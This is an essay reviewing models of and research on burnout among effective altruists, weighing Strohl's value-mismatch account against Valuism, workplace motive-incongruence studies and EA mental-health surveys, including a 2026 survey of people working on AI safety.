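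Strohl's model doesn't give the developer much of an excuse, because it predicts that people who neglect most of their drives will burn out, and he seems to neglect hardly any. He could give 12% for a year and see what happens. The woman's position is no better supported, since she has no evidence that her methods would work for him.

In *You're enough*, a productivity coach also compares people who give 50% with people who give 10%. The coach admires the first group but deeply respects anyone who gives 10% to the most effective charities. The coach also wants EAs to be able to say that long hours don't work for them. Many of the ambitious EAs the coach sees struggle to meet their own unrealistic expectations.

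Matt Beard, a career adviser at the EA organisation 80,000 Hours, argued on the EA Forum in February 2026 that altruistic people should aim much higher and work much harder. In about 500 advising calls over the past year, people had often asked him how good they needed to become and how many hours it would take. Beard thinks ambition should match the size of the problem. He regrets that so much of it goes to other things, as with the sushi chef Jiro Ono, who left for work before his sons woke and came home after they were asleep. C. S. Lewis wrote in 1948 that if the atomic bomb came, people should be doing "sensible and human things" when it did. Beard accepts this for most people, but not for those working on AI.

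Beard acknowledges that burnout is horrible and says that an hour of practice a day for a year achieves more than a couple of frantic weekends. He also thinks people can raise their ambition, partly by spending time with ambitious people. This advice is awkward for anyone who accepts Strohl's account, in which the character picked up "should" values from the people around them. Ambitious friends might strengthen a person's drives, which would give that person more energy, or they might only change what the person thinks they ought to want, which would make burnout more likely. Beard's stories of famous strivers can't show which of these happens, because he chose people who had succeeded.

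One reader told Beard that in their first few years as an EA they had valued their own happiness only as a means to doing more good, and that this had been a disaster. Another had noticed that working 60 or 70 hours a week narrows a person's attention. Some of this reader's ambitious friends had drifted into less useful projects, such as automating laboratories when they had meant to work on ageing. So overwork can reduce people's impact even if they never burn out.

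### Being moved by something and endorsing it

Firinn's developer says that if a button could make him want to give away 30% of his income, he would probably press it, because he believes that would be right. On Strohl's definition, giving 30% is not one of his values, since he has no drive to do it. But he hasn't made the mistake Strohl warns about, because he knows he doesn't want to give more, even though he thinks it would be better if he did. Defining values as drives may help him predict what will exhaust him, but he can't use that definition to decide whether to press the button.

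Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician who founded the self-help research nonprofit Clearer Thinking, has a philosophy called Valuism that leaves more room for such cases. It asks people to work out their intrinsic values, the things they value for their own sake, and then use effective methods to create more of them. Greenberg and Ace treat valuing as a judgement the brain makes when a person considers some state of the world. They distinguish it from wanting, because a devout nun may feel strong sexual desire and still judge that having sex would be bad. They also distinguish it from accepting an argument, since someone may be unable to fault a friend's case against destroying plants yet feel nothing at the thought of a dead plant.

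Strohl would count the nun's desire as a true value, along with whatever drive stops her from acting on it. On that view, the nun cannot say which of the two she endorses. Greenberg and Ace can make this distinction because they hold that habits, urges and imitation guide most behaviour, and that intrinsic values guide much less of it. A commenter on *Valuism* rejected this contrast, arguing that values are inferences people make about the source of their behaviour, and that culture and bodily pleasure have already shaped that source.

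Greenberg and Ace suggest that people identify their intrinsic values by imagining each thing they value without any of its good consequences. They describe a woman who thought she valued freedom for itself, then realised that she wouldn't care about it if free people were no happier. In *Intrinsic Values*, Greenberg (2018) told an EA conference that most people don't know all their intrinsic values. His method has the same weakness as other introspection, since people can easily make up an answer to a question about an imaginary world.

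In *Should Effective Altruists be Valuists instead of utilitarians?*, Greenberg and Ace apply the method to EAs who say they value only the total of happiness minus suffering. They ask whether such a person would let someone they love suffer terribly for a 1% chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. On average this would spare 1.01 people for the one who suffers, so someone with only that value should agree to it. Greenberg doubts that anyone's values are really like this. He has seen people burn out severely after denying their other values, and he links to Strohl's essay as a theory of how this happens. He predicts that EAs who took up Valuism would still spend much of their time and energy on improving the world, but would be happier and burn out less.

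Valuism and Strohl's advice can still differ. A Valuist gives altruism a share of their effort from the start, based on how much they value it and how easily they can do good, whereas Strohl would have them thrive first and give what is left. The difference hardly matters for Bob. But a Valuist would advise someone who cares about strangers and finds helping them draining to do some of it anyway, and Greenberg and Ace make no claim like Strohl's that such work uses up motivation without restoring it. That person needs to know both what they think is worth doing and what they find rewarding as they do it, and psychologists have measured the gap between the two.

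## What research shows about value mismatch and burnout

Strohl wrote *My Model Of EA Burnout* from observation. One reader asked what research on burnout in general has found and whether EAs are an exception. Someone who knew Strohl's habits replied that Strohl usually observes something firsthand before reading about it, and had probably just reached the reading stage.

Psychologists study something close to Strohl's gap between true values and should values. They use the term "motive incongruence" for a gap between the goals people say they have and the activities that reward them emotionally. They measure goals with questionnaires, and motives by having people make up stories about pictures. According to *Personality systems interactions theory*, a paper on motivation in people with chronic pain, reaching personal goals predicts wellbeing only if the goals fit a person's motives. If so,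 an EA could achieve all their goals and gain little wellbeing from it. But a person can have low wellbeing without being burned out.

### Jobs that don't fit people's motives

Brandstätter, Job and Schulze (2016) studied burnout directly in *Motivational Incongruence and Well-Being at the Workplace*. They knew of no earlier study that had measured both what workers need and what their jobs supply, and related the two to burnout. They chose two unconscious motives, the affiliation motive (a need for warm, trusting relationships) and the power motive (a need to have an effect on other people).

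The researchers expected two kinds of mismatch to cause trouble. An outgoing accountant who works alone all day has a need the job never meets. A manager who feels awkward leading people has the opposite problem, because he must use willpower every day for work that gives him no satisfaction. The manager resembles Strohl's example of someone who goes to meetings without any drive to collaborate.

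In 2011 the researchers advertised on two Swiss websites about burnout, and they analyzed data from 97 full-time workers. Each worker looked briefly at five pictures, including a boxer and a nightclub scene, and wrote a story about each. Coders scored the stories for friendly relationships and for influence over others. The workers then described their jobs and filled in the Maslach Burnout Inventory, the most widely used burnout questionnaire, which covers exhaustion, cynicism and a person's sense of being effective.

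To test for mismatch, the researchers fitted this equation:

burnout = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

Here X is how much affiliation the job offers and Y is how strong the worker's affiliation motive is, both measured from the average. When the job and motive are equally far from average in opposite directions, Y = −X, and the equation becomes b₀ + (b₁ − b₂)X + (b₃ − b₄ + b₅)X². If b₃ − b₄ + b₅ is positive, burnout curves upwards as the mismatch grows in either direction.

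Affiliation mismatch was associated with higher burnout, whether a person's affiliation motive was stronger or weaker than the job's opportunities for affiliation. Power mismatch was associated with physical symptoms such as headaches and chest pain. Neither the affiliation motive nor the amount of affiliation in the job had much relationship with burnout on its own. Their correlations with burnout were 0.07 and 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, while workload's was 0.54.

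This study is the best evidence for Strohl's claim about neglect, because participants didn't have to know or name their own motives. But it is one survey of 97 people, many of whom presumably visited those websites because they were already worried about burnout. The equation has six coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from so few people. The two motives roughly match the drives for social harmony and power on Strohl's list of true values, but the study didn't measure anything like beauty, novelty or comfort. It also leaves out life outside work, where the accountant might have plenty of friends.

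The researchers compared people's motives with their jobs but did not ask what people believed they valued. A manager who dislikes leading, for example, may know that he dislikes it. The results therefore can't show whether being mistaken about one's drives does harm beyond causing one to neglect them.

### Goals and values that people can name

In *Personal goal facilitation, burnout and work engagement*, Tan and Tang (2026) asked a representative sample of 889 full-time workers in Singapore and a separate group of 228 schoolteachers to list three important personal goals and rate how far their job helped them reach each one. People whose jobs helped more tended to be less exhausted, with correlations of −0.20 among the workers and −0.28 among the teachers. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common, which here is 4% and 8%. The same calculation for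 workload and burnout in the Swiss study gives 29%, though the samples and questionnaires differ.

Strohl's character would have scored well on this measure. They had changed careers to help prevent a catastrophe, so they would have listed that as a goal and given their job a high rating. Based on the averages in Singapore, one would expect them to be less exhausted than most people.

Tan and Tang also measured how far people felt they were from the person they would ideally like to be and from the person they felt obliged to be. Exhaustion correlated 0.22 with the first gap among the workers and 0.25 among the teachers. The correlations with the second gap were 0.14 and 0.23. The second gap measures how far people fall short of their "ought self", which sounds like Strohl's should values, but Strohl's character burns out while living up to his duties. On average, people who meet their obligations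 are slightly less exhausted, which doesn't support Strohl's model. It doesn't refute the model either, because people who do their duty can also have a life that satisfies them.

Christina Maslach and Michael Leiter, two leading burnout researchers, treat values as one of six areas in which a person and a job can clash. The others are workload, control, reward, community and fairness. Their questionnaire includes the statement "Working here forces me to compromise my values." Tan and Tang cite several studies in which a clash of values predicted more burnout. But someone who has adopted their employer's values would disagree with the statement, so the questionnaire would miss the mismatch in the kind of EA Strohl describes. It would be more likely to detect one in a nurse whose hospital rushes patients out. Brandstätter and colleagues say that answers to the questionnaire are also hard to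 interpret, since someone who reports having enough time may have an easy job or be unusually good at a hard one.

Self-determination theory is a little closer to Strohl's model. It separates autonomous motivation, in which people act from interest or conviction, from controlled motivation, in which they act from pressure or guilt. *The psychological mechanism of basic psychological need frustration affecting job burnout*, a qualitative study from China, describes workers whose motivation shifted from autonomous to controlled after years in hostile workplaces, and finds that staying motivated then took more effort. This pattern fits an EA driven by guilt but not one who sincerely believes in the work, because the theory counts conviction as autonomous, whereas Strohl considers a conviction with no drive behind it only a should value.

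The Swiss and Singaporean researchers questioned each person once, so they can't tell whether the mismatch or the burnout came first. Burnout might make people feel that their job is unrelated to their goals. *Burnout and Emotions at Work*, a study of guilt in more than one country, notes that most research treats negative emotions as a cause of burnout, while a smaller body of work suggests the reverse. One of the studies it cites surveyed 941 schoolteachers twice. If burnout can come first, some EAs who trace their burnout to years of neglecting hobbies may have lost interest in them because they were already burning out.

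Tan and Tang included one small experiment, in which some of the teachers did a brief exercise affirming their important personal values before the main questions. It had no significant effect on burnout or on either gap. The exercise was a few minutes of reflection, far less than the new life Strohl recommends, so the result is weak evidence about whether that remedy works.

### Workload, control and support

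Workload has much stronger support as a cause of burnout than any mismatch of values. Brandstätter and colleagues cite earlier research in which workload and time pressure explained about 25–50% of the variation in burnout. The link between work stress and burnout is partly true by definition. The current International Classification of Diseases describes burnout as a consequence of chronic work stress, according to *Individual and Work-Related Predictors of Exhaustion in East and West Germany*. Someone whose job never strained them, but who broke down because they had stopped painting, would not meet that description.

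Another result in the same paper fits Strohl's model better. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory separately measures exhaustion from work and exhaustion in general, and the two correlated at 0.72. People worn out by their jobs tend to be worn out in general, as Strohl's character is on a free Saturday. But long hours could also cause general exhaustion in someone who has neglected none of their values.

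In November 2018, more than four years before Strohl's essay, a writer called Elizabeth posted a review of this research on the EA Forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism had commissioned it because many EAs were worried about burnout. The most popular model she found sorts working conditions into demands and resources. In this model, high demands, such as too much work or conflicting goals, lead to exhaustion. Scarce resources, such as little support or few chances to advance, lead to cynicism and a feeling of being ineffective.

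Research on autonomy partly tests DaystarEld's idea that responsibility without power burns people out. Elizabeth found that workers with little autonomy become cynical and feel ineffective, but that autonomy doesn't seem to affect exhaustion much. So lack of power may better explain why an EA stops believing that their work matters than why they become exhausted. The Swiss study gives some support to the part about responsibility. Workers who were responsible for other people's work, or often had to argue their position, reported more burnout, with a correlation of 0.22.

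Elizabeth found that social support was one of the few things that protected people from burnout, and that vague goals made it worse. Holidays helped, but the benefit lasted less than three weeks. This agrees with Torges's doubts about rest. It doesn't favour Strohl's model over the others, because a person who returns to an excessive workload will also be tired again within the month.

Elizabeth was disappointed in the research. It offered few specific remedies, and the Maslach inventory had a mixed record in telling burnout apart from depression and anxiety, which makes it harder to know what these correlations measure. She also suspected that burnout comes in several types that the questionnaires can't distinguish. People who hate their job may burn out differently from people who love it so much that they give too much. She thought the second type was more common among EAs than among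 the people studied.

### Whether EAs burn out more, or differently

One of Strohl's readers had seen no difference between burnout in EAs and in other office workers, and said that if there was none, they would be sceptical of any model specific to EA. That is a fair objection to explanations that rely on the movement's enormous stakes. It matters less for Strohl's mechanism, which could apply equally to a lawyer who has come to believe they ought to care about making partner.

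The commenter who predicted that Strohl would turn to the literature thought EAs did burn out more than people elsewhere. They had discussed burnout with about twenty people in five years, mostly people who had been in the movement for over five years or held fairly senior jobs. Many said burnout had wrecked at least a year of their life, and the rest knew someone for whom it had. These conversations are good evidence that severe cases are not rare, but poor evidence that EAs burn out at a higher rate, since most people with five years in any demanding field probably know a colleague who broke down. Another commenter had often heard social workers complain of burnout, and suggested comparing EAs with people in other fields.

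Nobody is known to have done that, according to *Positive effects of EA on mental health* (2025) by Wise, Low and Darnell, who work on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism. They point out that people have called burnout a widespread problem in healthcare, teaching and social work, and that nobody knows how people in EA would have fared without it.

Several surveys have asked EAs about their mental health. In *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, 158 of 322 people (49%) said they could use support with burnout, fewer than for anxiety or depression. But the organisers wanted to hear from EAs who were already struggling, and removed four early respondents who weren't.

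In *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*, Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas (2023) report on a survey that invited anyone who wanted to improve or maintain their mental health or productivity. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life at 6.6 out of 10 on average, against 7.3 in the European Union in 2018. The organisers warn that people who are struggling were more likely to take part, so the figures can't show how common anything is among EAs. About 61% of respondents gave themselves 7 to 9 out of 10 for living up to their values. This would seem to count against Strohl's model if they meant the values they actually have, but they may have meant the values they think they should have.

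Wise and colleagues consider the general EA Survey of 2022 the largest and most representative source. In it, 37% of respondents said that their experience of EA had improved their mental health, 36% that it had made no difference, and 16% that it had made things worse. More involved people were more likely to report a change, in either direction. This is roughly what Strohl's model would predict if EA is good for people whose drives match its values and bad for those who have overestimated the match. But greater involvement in almost anything, such as a church or a start-up, might produce the same spread.

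People who left because they had burned out would mostly be missing from that survey. One EA Forum commenter doubted that there were very many of them, reasoning that if many unhappy people left after a couple of years, the long-standing members who remained should report better effects than newcomers. Newcomers reported slightly better effects. This check is sensible, but it could miss a real problem if EA also wears down the people who stay, because the two effects could cancel out.

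Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg's organisation, opened a survey on 4 June 2026 about the psychological challenges of working on problems such as AI safety, animal welfare and global health. Anyone who did such work or had done it in the past could answer anonymously. Greenberg discussed the results in an 80,000 Hours interview, which took place on 12 and 15 June according to the interviewer, Rodriguez (2026). By then, between 60 and 110 people had answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45.

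Burnout was among the most common complaints, and 59% of respondents reported some experience of it. Greenberg said the word could mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. About 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving, though very few seemed to have a clinical disorder. The burnout figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way even if the 80 respondents had been randomly selected, and they instead chose to answer a survey about psychological challenges.

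Greenberg's explanation in the interview was close to Strohl's. He thinks people have dozens of drives, and that the reasoning part of the mind forms principles but can't override the drives. When the principles don't fit the drives, the result is inner conflict. The percentages don't test this explanation, because someone with too much work could report the same problems.

In August 2026 Julian Hazell used the results to argue on the EA Forum that mental health is a big problem in AI safety work, although the survey also covered people working on other causes. Hazell used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to estimate how much output the field was losing as a result, and got 6–7% of the total, with a likely range of 3–13%. Hazell had only skimmed the model's reasoning but thought the true loss was probably larger.

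A commenter then used a GPT model to find figures for early-career academics, who also tend to be ambitious and compete for status.

| Problem | 2026 survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54%, including worry | 39% had symptoms in one study, 17% in another |
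| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24–27% had symptoms of depression |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51%, because of work-related mental health |

The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and it includes no figure for burnout. Still, the 2026 respondents don't look like a different sort of person. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety like to blame the importance of their work because that explanation is flattering, when the causes may be long hours, poor boundaries and an uncertain career. *6 Non-Obvious Mental Health Issues Specific to AI Safety*, by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, takes the opposite view and describes patterns highly specific to this group. A therapist sees problems that a survey misses, but mainly in people who have sought help.

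Someone objected that academia is notorious for bad pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If AI safety workers do just as badly as academics, they argued, something else must be hurting them. Someone else replied that much of the field also moves from one short contract to the next. Many people enter through programmes that last at most three to five months, then have to apply for the next grant or job. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another at some point. If insecurity is the main cause, people in permanent posts should burn out noticeably less than those on fellowships, whereas if Strohl is right, a permanent contract won't help much unless the person also returns to the things they gave up.
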